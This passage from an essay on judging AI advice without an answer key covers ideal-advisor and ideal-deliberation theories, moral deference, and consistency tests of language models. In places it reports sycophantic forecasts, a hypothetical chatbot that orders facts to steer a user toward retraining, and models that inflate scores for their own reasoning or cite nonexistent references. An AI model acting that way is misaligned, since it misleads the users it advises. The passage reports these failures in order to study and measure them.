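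In Sobel's view, we need information because only someone with an accurate idea of an option, including what it would feel like, can want the option as it really is. If Maria wants to be a nurse but imagines the job as it looks on television, in a sense she wants the television version. There are independent facts about what nursing would be like for Maria, and information helps her see them. Sobel insists that these aren't facts about what is good for her, so a subjectivist can accept them.

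He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between samples, vary the order and make sure no taste of toothpaste remains. These precautions make sense even though nobody thinks there is a correct favourite flavour apart from what the person likes.

Sobel's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it helps decide which improvements matter. Maria-Plus needs to know what a night shift feels like because that affects whether Maria wants nursing or only a fantasy of it. She doesn't obviously need to know all of physics. The reply gives less support to changing what kind of person she is, such as by giving her empathy she has never had. In the abstract of a talk, Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory.

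Maria should want to know her advisor's verdict, and the dispute makes little difference to that. A well-informed advisor is more likely to recognize what is good for her if there is an independent truth about it, and even if there isn't, the advisor knows better than Maria which life Maria would want once she understood both.

### Estimating a verdict that nobody has heard

Evaluators have no ideal advisor to consult, so they can't count how often an AI agrees with one and have to estimate the advisor's verdicts from something observable. Railton warns that even measuring people's ordinary preferences can change them, because asking someone to reflect on a preference may affect it.

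Hindsight is the most natural substitute. Evaluators could ask workers five years later whether they would make the same choice again. Railton thinks that experience often brings what people want closer to what is good for them. If Lonnie repeatedly felt better after clear drinks and worse after milk, he might come to want clear drinks when he travelled. But he could learn this from many drinks, each affecting him within hours, while Maria will probably retrain only once. Five years later she will know only the life she chose and will still have to imagine the other. If she is content, it may be because nursing suited her, because she grew used to it, or because she wants to believe that the sacrifice was worthwhile. If her hospital happens to have an unusually bad manager, she may regret advice that her advisor would have endorsed.

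Maria could instead ask people who have taken each path. Sobel notes that people sensibly ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. For a choice of career, it is harder to find someone similar enough, and the people who are easy to find may not be typical. Suppose 100 former factory workers start nursing courses. After five years, 60 are working as nurses, and 48 of them recommend it. Of the 40 who left, only 8 do. If Maria asks those working on a hospital ward, 80% will recommend nursing, compared with 56% of everyone who started. The people who stayed in town can tell her about that life, but most will have no experience of nursing. Like Sobel's advisor who lives one life after another, former factory workers who became nurses have tried both kinds of work, but always in the same order, and the factory may have been a better or worse place then than it is now.

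The third method is to give people more information and see what they then prefer. Maria could spend a week on a ward and talk to a care assistant before she decides. This is good advice in any case, but partial information can move someone away from the choice they would make with full information. Suppose Maria's true enjoyment of nursing would be 8 out of 10, which gives nursing a total of 6.8 and puts it ahead of the care job. Her original guess of 9 leads her to the same choice. If she visits the ward on its worst night of the year and lowers her estimate to 5, the total drops to 5.6 and she picks the care job. Her estimate is now three points off instead of one, even though everything she saw was real.

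A person's preferences after learning more are especially weak evidence if the AI supplied the information. A chatbot that favours retraining could describe the pay and the friendships first and mention the night shifts last. If Maria then agreed with its advice, her agreement would mainly show that the chatbot had persuaded her. An evaluator should get the information elsewhere, or at least vary its order and wording to see whether her preference changes. Asking the chatbot to speak as a fully informed Maria doesn't help either, because the reply comes from the same model and is based on the same message.

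The methods go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is better evidence than any one alone. If most people who started the course recommend it, including a fair number who left, and Maria still wants to take it after a week on the ward, her advisor would probably tell her to retrain. She should be less confident if the college chose both the people she spoke to and the ward she visited.

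## Can moral and political answers be judged by what ideal deliberation would conclude?

A better-informed Maria might want the actual Maria to leave town even if leaving wronged her father, so her verdict can't settle what Maria owes him. Settling that takes a judge who is fair to them both. Philosophers have proposed several such judges. They hold that a moral answer is correct, or at least well supported, if people would reach it by reasoning under good enough conditions. An AI system's moral answers would then be reliable to the extent that they match the conclusions of such reasoning. The proposals differ on who should do the reasoning and under what conditions.

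### One impartial observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth suggested that moral statements are about how an ideal observer would react. On his theory, "It would be wrong for Maria to leave" means roughly that any ideal observer would disapprove of her leaving. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the qualities Firth gave this observer:

- She knows every non-moral fact.
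- She can picture and use all these facts at once.
- She is disinterested, so she favours no particular person.
- She is dispassionate, so emotions don't sway her.
- She is consistent.
- In all other respects she is a normal human being.

Limiting the observer to knowledge of non-moral facts keeps the theory from being circular. If the observer also knew what was right, the theory would reduce to the claim that the right thing is whatever someone who knows what is right approves of.

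The AI's answer, that Maria doesn't owe it to her father to stay, meets this standard if an ideal observer would not disapprove of her leaving. Impartiality alone doesn't determine whether the observer would disapprove. Someone who cares no more about Maria's father than about the patients Maria would nurse might accept her leaving, but could also approve of a rule that people give extra care to their own parents. It is also hard to guess how someone with unlimited knowledge would feel about her leaving.

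### Fitting principles and judgements together

The American philosopher John Rawls described a method that real people can at least begin. To reach reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree. Suppose Maria believes three things:

1. She ought to stay with her father.
2. Her friend Tom did nothing wrong when he left his ailing mother to work abroad.
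3. Adult children ought to stay near parents who need them.

Her principle supports her judgement about herself but implies that Tom was wrong. She could accept that, or she could change the principle to "Adult children ought to make sure that parents who need care get it", which lets both of them leave if someone else can help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a narrow and a wide version of the method. In the narrow version, Maria looks for principles that fit her initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. In the wide version, she considers all the plausible principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology, and she may change any of her judgements. Nobody could finish the wide version, and Rawls treated it as an ideal to move towards. An AI's answer would meet this standard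 if Maria would accept it in wide equilibrium.

Rawls wanted people to start from judgements they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. Maria is upset and has a lot at stake, so her views about Tom may be a better starting point than her views about herself.

### Everyone affected

Maria could apply Rawls's method by herself, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought moral questions require real discussion, partly because people easily misjudge each other's interests. His discourse principle says that norms are valid only if everyone they might affect could agree to them in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, nobody may exclude or threaten anyone, everyone has an equal chance to speak, and only the better argument should change people's minds.

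On this view, the AI's answer is correct if it follows from a norm that everyone affected could accept, perhaps one that lets adult children move away when a parent has other help. If Maria's father tells her to go only because he is ashamed to ask for help, his agreement is little evidence that he could accept that norm. An AI can only guess what he would say in a better conversation, because it hasn't had one with him.

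### What humanity would wish for

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of ideal deliberation as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

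He names three things that make such wishes harder to act on. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. If the wishes are too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

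An AI's answer would meet this standard if humanity's extrapolated wishes clearly supported it. Those wishes might not cover Maria's question, since Yudkowsky suggested that they should produce a small set of background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI should aim for, argues that nobody can apply the standard without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes starting from requirements such as accuracy and honesty, because almost any goal depends on them.

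### Would they all reach the same answer?

Suppose 1,000 people with different values deliberate about Maria's question under ideal conditions, and 700 conclude that she may leave while 300 conclude that she must stay. If the standard requires everyone to agree, there is no correct answer. If a majority is enough, the AI was right. If each person's conclusion holds only for that person, Maria has to know which group she would have ended up in.

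Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. For example, people once disagreed deeply about slavery, and hardly anyone defends it now. He thought disagreements often persist because one side has accepted the word of an authority instead of thinking the matter through.

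The history of slavery gives Smith some support, but wars and economic change helped end it along with arguments, and people who grow up after a practice has gone may reject it without having reasoned about it. Allan Gibbard offered a more abstract counterexample, a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Smith has to call this Caligula irrational, even though he makes no mistakes of fact or logic and it is hard to say what further reasoning would change his mind.

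Ordinary cultural differences may be a bigger problem for this approach than hypothetical cases about emperors. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover, and argues that people have the particular morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also avoids assuming that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. If Maria's church and her friends at the plant disagree about what daughters owe their fathers, more information about her father's health may not lead them to agree.

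Even one person could reach different conclusions. Maria could reach equilibrium either by condemning Tom or by changing her principle, and Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise didn't reduce the effect.

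T. M. Scanlon responds to disagreement by looking for the point where two people's reasoning diverged and asking whether one of them made a worse decision there. If neither did, both conclusions may be equally justified. This approach is sensible, but an evaluator who used it would sometimes have to accept opposite answers to the same question. In those cases, a reply that explained both positions might be better than one that confidently chose either.

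Real deliberation offers limited evidence about Smith's prediction. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions, study balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report that in a set of American polls the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, 57.0% of the participants who took a side were in favour at the start and 59.2% at the end, so about two in five were still opposed. Smith could rightly reply that a few days of discussion falls far short of full rationality, but for the same reason such polls can't confirm his prediction.

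### Conditions that decide the result in advance

The conditions of ideal deliberation can also favour a conclusion before anyone starts reasoning. Rawls suggested discarding hesitant judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is hesitantly drawn to equality and liberty. Following Rawls's suggestion would remove the judgements that might have changed his mind.

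The same worry applies to using Firth's observer to judge Maria's case. Giubilini and Savulescu take "dispassionate" to rule out the influence of love and compassion. If part of what Maria owes her father comes from their love for each other, a judge without such feelings may miss it, but a loving judge might see a duty where there is only affection. We can't choose between these judges without already having a view about how love matters morally.

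Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people nicer and thought it might leave out other influences. Someone who believes that nice daughters stay with their fathers could get the verdict she wants by building her idea of niceness into the process. Deliberative polls have a milder version of this problem, because someone has to choose what the briefing materials include.

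Some conditions are easier to defend than others. Almost anyone would agree that Maria should know how ill her father is before she decides. Making the judge nicer or less emotional is harder to justify without relying on a moral view, and Enoch's question about why we should improve the judge at all also applies. Wide reflective equilibrium lets people revise the conditions along with everything else, but critics such as Peter Singer complain that a method that can accommodate every objection is nearly empty.

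### An adviser that uses the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software that would imitate Firth's observer in some ways but leave the basic principles to the user. Their artificial moral advisor would work roughly like this:

1. It asks the user what she considers right in various situations and works out her principles.
2. It gathers the facts that matter according to those principles.
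3. It ranks her options by how well they comply.

Each answer has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this," which is easier to check than a plain verdict. If Maria says that family comes before career, the advisor might tell her to stay, and she could check whether that advice follows from her principle. But the proposal is closer to the fit standard than to Firth's theory, and like the fit standard, it can't settle whether family should come first.

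It also has the same difficulty with bad values as the fit standard. Giubilini and Savulescu would add basic moral filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. They suggest consulting a group of moral experts about these filters, but the experts' answers would also need a standard to be judged by.

A more promising part of the proposal is its account of advice that seems wrong. A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, might be advised to give away half her income. She could decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. The advisor would then have helped her towards reflective equilibrium even though she rejected its advice.

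Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built a system along these lines. Several language models take a dilemma through 20 steps, which include comparing a first judgement with principles, producing counterarguments and revising the judgement. The researchers ran four designs 500 times each. Designs that used several different models scored higher on how well they justified their advice and how closely it matched ethical norms. However, the system's own models gave the scores, and Kim and Ahn acknowledge that the results don't show the advice is morally valid.

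### Can an AI estimate the result?

Language models can predict many of the moral judgements people make now. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans. It also reports that larger models' choices are close to average human preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, though more extreme. But predicting current opinion is different from predicting what people would think after ideal deliberation. For example, in a society that accepted slavery, a model that predicted opinion perfectly would have labelled slavery as acceptable.

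Models may also be too decisive. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that, even when the instructions allowed them to abstain, models rarely expressed indecision about moral dilemmas that left many people undecided. If ideal deliberators would remain undecided about Maria's father, a firm answer would misrepresent their conclusion.

Deliberative polls provide a closer comparison. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion after the policy chats tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, the chats didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers suggest that sycophancy might explain this, but they didn't test it. A user's opinion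 can also move in the right direction and still end up far from where deliberation would have taken it.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the whole discussion, giving six models the profiles of real respondents from the South Korean nuclear survey. Before any discussion, the share of simulated citizens in favour of finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, compared with 57% of the real panel. After three rounds of debate, most simulated citizens opposed finishing the reactors in all six models, while most of the real panel still supported it. The simulated debates were much less extensive than the real three-day session, which may explain part of the difference.

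In another experiment, Jang and colleagues ran debates on Korean policy questions among groups of six simulated citizens. On six of seven questions, the groups ended with similar views whether their members all started on one side, all started on the other, or were evenly split. This agreement probably came from the model that all the simulated citizens ran on, because in five of the six models, the average result was nearly the same when the citizens couldn't see what the others had said. So although the agreement resembles the convergence Smith predicted, it is poor evidence about where people with different values would converge.

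Discussion between models may also push the verdict in a particular direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models made more utilitarian moral judgements after group discussion than alone. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that partisans simulated with GPT-5.1 became more hostile to the other party after reading balanced information, whereas real people became less hostile.

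This removes the most obvious reason for trusting a model's estimate of what ideal deliberation would conclude. If simulations had repeatedly predicted how real panels change their minds, it would have been reasonable to trust them somewhat about longer and better discussions. The estimate could still be right, because real panels aren't ideal.

A model could instead help people reflect and then record what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this through guided conversations that help people turn vague values into definite preferences. But the guide may influence what people conclude. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested this by having people talk to a model that favoured either moral rules or good consequences, then measuring their own moral leanings and their support for 11 policies. Someone who agrees with a chatbot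 after an hour of guided reflection might have reached a different conclusion with another chatbot.

### Being right without understanding why

Suppose an AI could perfectly predict the outcome of ideal deliberation and told Maria only that she may leave. The British philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that there would still be something wrong with taking its word for it. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from a trustworthy source, but thinks they don't gain moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is right or wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases.

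Maria would notice her lack of understanding if her father asked why she was going and she could only say that a reliable system had approved it. She also wouldn't know what to do if his health got worse, because she wouldn't know whether the permission had depended on his health. Hills adds that morally admirable people act for the reasons that make their actions right. Someone who visits a sick friend only because an app told her to does the right thing without acting for those reasons.

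Defenders of moral deference reply that people often have good reason to trust someone else's judgement. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, especially when, like Maria, they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement. Enoch, who also questioned the improved judge, defends deference because mistakes can harm other people. If Maria got questions like hers right 70% of the time and her adviser got them right 90% of the time, deferring would cut her risk of error from 30% to 10%. If she refused to defer in order to protect her own understanding, she would expose her father to a greater risk of being wronged.

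Enoch's argument is convincing when the adviser is more reliable, and understanding seems less important than not wronging someone. But nobody has measured an AI's success rate on questions like Maria's, so she doesn't know whether the 90% figure applies. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that artificial moral experts can exist only if moral expertise is possible, which is disputed.

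The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Hills doesn't object to taking advice if the person thinks it through for herself, and Enoch doesn't object to understanding, so both can recommend a reply that gives reasons. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar view, that artificial moral advisors should encourage users to reflect and question assumptions instead of acting as authorities.

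### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

This suggests judging a moral answer partly by its reasons. Suppose two replies both tell Maria she may leave. One says that she has to live her own life. The other says that her father mainly needs someone to check on him every day, that her sister next door has agreed to do so, and that the answer would change if he came to need constant care. If leaving is permissible, both verdicts are correct, but the second reply is much more useful because Maria can check its facts, object to its assumption that her sister's visits are a good enough substitute for her own, and reconsider if her sister moves away.

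An evaluator could ask whether a reply's factual claims are true, whether they support its verdict, and whether it leaves out something that people on the other side consider important. These questions don't require knowing what ideal deliberators would conclude. Jang and colleagues suggest that simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinions, although they couldn't test whether the arguments covered real people's views. Maria could ask for the strongest case that she must stay and see whether it contains anything she hadn't considered.

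Reasons that look good can still mislead. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, simulated citizens who never saw each other's arguments scored at least as high for justification as those who debated. GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies gave them an average of 1.95. A model therefore shouldn't grade its own reasons. Even with independent graders, well-argued replies could reach opposite verdicts on Maria's question. She would then have to decide which reasons matter more, but she could at least explain her decision to her father.

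## What can consistency tests show when no answer can be checked?

Nobody yet knows whether Maria's plant will close. But if an AI system gives it a 70% chance of closing and a 45% chance of staying open, at least one of those numbers is wrong. We can find such conflicts without an answer key if we know how the answers to different questions should be related.

Pres, Li and colleagues describe two such relations in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). Write f(x) for a model's answer to a message x, and g for a change to the message. If the change shouldn't matter, the answer should be invariant:

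f(g(x)) = f(x).

If the change should matter, the answer should change to match, which they call equivariance:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

If Maria adds that it is raining, the forecast should stay at 70%. If she asks whether the plant will stay open instead of whether it will close, the forecast should change to 30%.

Which details should matter depends on the question. Maria's remark that she has always wanted to be a nurse has no bearing on whether the plant closes, so a forecast that changes when she mentions it fails the test. Sycophancy is often a failure of this kind. But the same remark is a reason to recommend nursing, and career advice that ignored it would suit her badly. When the question is about her father, people disagree about which details should matter. Someone who thinks Maria owes him more because he paid for her schooling would expect that detail to change the answer, while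 others would not.

### Testing advice the way economists test surveys

Cleaner rivers have no market price, so economists estimate their value by asking people what they would pay for them. Economists can't check the answers against a price, but over several decades they have developed a framework for judging them. Alexander and Kling apply this framework to language models. Its concepts are easiest to understand as questions about an AI's advice.

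| Concept | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test pose the question it claims to pose? | Check that the message describes a realistic redundancy offer and not a textbook case the model may remember |
| Theoretical validity | Does the advice respond to what should matter, in the right direction, and ignore the rest? | Double the course fees and see whether the model becomes less keen on retraining |
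| Convergent validity | Do different ways of asking lead to the same conclusion? | Ask whether Maria should retrain, then ask for a ranking of her options |
| Criterion validity | Does what the model recommends match what it does? | Let it send off applications for Maria and see whether it picks the course it recommended |
| Reliability | Does the answer survive repetition? | Ask again in fresh chats and after an update |
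| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? | See whether the forecast improves when Maria writes that she dreads a closure |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it takes the stakes to be real? | Tell it in one version that Maria will resign tomorrow if it advises her to |

Theoretical validity is the most useful concept here, because testing it requires only a prediction about what should change the answer. Criterion validity, incentive compatibility and consequentiality are harder to apply to models, because a model never has to pay for anything.

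Alexander and Kling tried the framework on a 2023 survey in which American households voted on policies to improve water quality in return for a yearly tax over five years. They asked six models to advise a family of four on how to vote. Someone who would pay less for a bigger improvement than for a smaller one may just be confused, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

The nine policies combined three improvements with three regions: the family's own watershed, an equally large one elsewhere, and the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger. Each policy came at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and for household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. With ten runs of every combination, the total was

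6 models × 9 policies × 10 taxes × 3 incomes × 10 runs = 16,200 votes,

only two of which were unreadable. A model's valuation of a policy was the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes.

The simplest prediction is that support falls as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, whatever the tax, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was elsewhere, but voted yes at almost any tax when it was the family's own. Among the two newest models, the share of yes votes at $3,000 fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

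Valuations should also depend on how much the family gets. The whole region contains the family's own watershed, so improving all of it should be worth at least as much as improving the watershed alone. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value than the watershed in five of eight comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. All the models did well on two easier tests. Valuations were lower for the distant watershed in all 33 scored comparisons, and they never fell as income rose in 69 comparisons.

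Results were worse on the tests of convergent validity. In an earlier round, the researchers had asked the four older models for the highest tax worth paying. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet it later voted yes every time at a tax of $3,000 for a family with a lower income. Its answers in the earlier round were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it had to give only a number.

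The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, passed every scored test of economic theory, but at an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. For example, people would pay about $316 a year for a one-level improvement in the local watershed, while Sonnet 5 valued it at $1,155 and Terra at $1,623. This doesn't prove the models wrong, because people's answers to such surveys are uncertain too. But the human mean is a sensible first guess at what an average family wants, so advice this far from it would probably fit most families badly.

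The two models also disagree with each other. For a one-level improvement across the whole region, Sonnet 5's estimated valuation is $1,463 and Terra's is $2,066. At a tax of $1,700, Sonnet 5 would usually recommend that the family vote no, and Terra would usually recommend that the same family vote yes. Unless the two votes are about equally good for the family, one model's advice is bad, and the tests of theory can't show which.

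Alexander and Kling acknowledge the experiment's limits. It covers one survey about one good, with only ten runs at each tax, and the first round was exploratory. Because the taxes stopped at $3,000, many comparisons passed by default. The option "No" always came before "Yes", so a habit of choosing the second option could explain why some models voted yes at any price. The two newest models had no dates in their names, so they may have changed between rounds. A model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, or because it had learned from the economics literature which answers pass such tests.

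Convergent validity seems to be a problem for moral questions as well. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) measured which values small open models favoured in everyday dilemmas. They compared the actions the models chose in short answers with the arguments the models put first in long ones, and the two measures correlated only weakly. The order of arguments may be a poor measure of what a model favours, and larger models may do better. Still, we may learn little from a test that collects one-word answers about the long reply that Maria reads.

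### Putting a price on a contradiction

Probability theory makes more exact predictions than economics. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten checks, of which four would apply to Maria's case like this:

- The chances that the plant closes and that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
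- The plant can't be more likely to close within one year than within two.
- The chance that it closes and Maria finds a nursing job must equal the chance that it closes, multiplied by the chance that she finds one if it closes.

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measured how much money someone could make from each by arbitrage, which means placing bets that profit whatever happens. Suppose the AI system gives the plant a 70% chance of closing and a 45% chance of surviving, and has to trade at those odds. Someone sells it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the plant closes, and another for 45 cents that pays $1 if the plant survives. The seller collects $1.15, pays out exactly $1, and keeps 15 cents either way. The betting rule Paleka and colleagues use is more complicated, and penalises errors more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

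Two forecasts that conflict in this way can always be improved as a pair. If the system changed them to 62.5% and 37.5%, the sum of their squared errors would fall from 0.2925 to 0.2813 if the plant closed, and from 0.7925 to 0.7813 if it survived. But the change may make the 70% forecast worse. If the plant closes, 70% was a better forecast than 62.5%, and the whole improvement comes from correcting the other number.

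Paleka and colleagues also checked whether inconsistent forecasters were less accurate. They tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions whose outcomes were known, and calculated the correlation between arbitrage profits and Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
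|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the simplest check tended to be less accurate, while results on the conditional probability check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to be better at everything, and the researchers tested only a few forecasters.

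In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer match between consistency and accuracy in 15 more recent models. They asked each model 14 related questions about a share's return on the next trading day, and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against its answers. Ranking the models by this profit and by Brier score gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the profits varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes in training.

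Most of their further experiments used a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. It gave identical answers in five repeats 95% of the time, so most of its contradictions weren't random slips. The contradictions grew when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". They almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one message, presumably because the model could then make its answers agree. Evaluators should therefore ask related questions in separate chats, as different users would.

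Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other consistency checks. Training for accuracy doesn't remove every contradiction either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on real outcomes reduced most consistency violations but increased contradictions between forecasts for an event and its negation by 46%.

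In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling a GPT-5.1 forecaster's conflicting answers. Having a language model without special training reconcile them removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method trains a model to read the reasoning behind all the conflicting forecasts before revising them. It left some violations but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, and without that reasoning the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts.

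### Does a model keep its stance?

In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) looked for contradictions in models' replies about public controversies. They used a language model to turn about 115,000 disputes described on Wikipedia into pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model then rated how well the stances in the two replies agreed, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement).

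Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, compared with 25 for GPT-4o and 19 for the chat version of GPT-5. Refusals help a model on this test, because refusing both prompts earns 100 and refusing one earns 50. Refusals account for about 30 of Haiku's 69 points but about 7 of Sonnet's 68, so they can't fully explain the gap between the two companies' models.

A model with a stable view may still score low, because the prompts are close to requests for a speech, and a debate coach can write a speech for each side without being confused. But a user who asks a leading question sees only one of the two replies and may take it for the model's considered opinion. A model that defended sweatshops in reply to both prompts would score 100, so a high score doesn't show that the stance is a good one, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

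### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Evaluators can also look for faults inside a single answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and designed a series of checks for AI answers to them:

1. A model reads only the answer and guesses what the question was. If the guess is far from the real question, the answer probably missed the point.
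2. A model looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. A model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The checks are mainly meant to rule out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. Nie and colleagues tested them on 500 hard exam questions with known answers. The rates they report imply that 65 of the 500 AI answers were right, and that the strictest version of the checks passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Answers that passed were therefore right 40% of the time, compared with 13% for all answers. But 49 of the 460 rejected answers (11%) were also right, so rejection was very weak evidence against an answer.

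Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the checks. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of these and accepted 10. A common fault, which the checks had missed, was citing references that don't exist. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had chosen questions with objective answers that an expert could eventually verify, which rules out questions like Maria's about her father.

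### Consistent and wrong

If two answers can't both be true, at least one is false, even if we can't tell which. But agreement between answers doesn't show that any of them is true. A forecaster who mistakes a 2.5% monthly chance of closure for 5% will put the chance of closure at 46% within one year, 71% within two and 84% within three. These figures are consistent with each other, but all are much too high. A forecaster who gives 50% to everything passes the checks on negation and rewording, though not the one on conditional probabilities.

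Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* why more tests of this kind can't remove the problem. Theorems in decision theory show that if someone's choices follow certain rules, some set of beliefs and goals would make sense of them. If an AI prefers nursing to the care job, the care job to the plant, and the plant to nursing, no scoring of the three options could produce those preferences. But passing shows only that some beliefs and goals fit, and Andrews points out that they "could be terrible". An adviser that ranked Maria's options by how much the nursing college would earn could be perfectly consistent.

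A pass is still some evidence if good advisers pass more often than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of good advisers pass a test and 60% of bad ones do. Someone who starts 50% confident that an adviser is good should be 61% confident after a pass and 11% confident after a failure. A failure is more informative than a pass whenever nearly all good advisers pass and many bad ones do too. If developers train their models on the test, more bad advisers will pass, and a pass will be even weaker evidence.

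### When a failure counts against a particular answer

A failed consistency test counts directly against an answer only if that answer is one of those in conflict. Maria can therefore learn very little from GPT-4o's valuations of rivers about whether it is right about her father.

The conflict between answers also has to be real. If nursing and the care job suit Maria equally well, an AI that recommends one on Monday and the other on Tuesday hasn't made a mistake on either day, unless it called one of them clearly better. Rewording a question may also change its meaning. "Will the plant close?" and "Will production stop?" can have different answers if the owner keeps a warehouse open. Andrews adds that evaluators should test a model within one role, since it isn't clear that its answers as a union adviser and as an investor ought to agree.

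Contradictory moral answers are harder to classify. Suppose an AI tells Maria she may leave, but tells her colleague Tom, whose situation is the same in every way that matters, that he must stay with his father. If there are moral facts, at least one answer is wrong. An error theorist, who denies that there are moral facts, could still object that an adviser who gives opposite answers to people in the same situation gives neither of them any guidance.

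Sometimes the test also shows which answer to doubt. If the forecast is 50% after a neutral message and 70% after Maria adds that she is frightened, the 70% is more doubtful, because her fear is probably not new evidence about the plant. The 50% may be wrong too, but this test gives no reason to think so. If the forecasts are 70% for closure and 45% for survival, the test doesn't show which to doubt more, so both deserve less trust until someone looks at the reasoning behind them.

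Even a real contradiction may not change what Maria should do. On her original weights, retraining is better than staying at the plant once the chance of closure exceeds 35%. A 45% chance of survival implies a 55% chance of closure, so retraining is still the better choice.

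## Is it enough to do better than the user's realistic alternatives?

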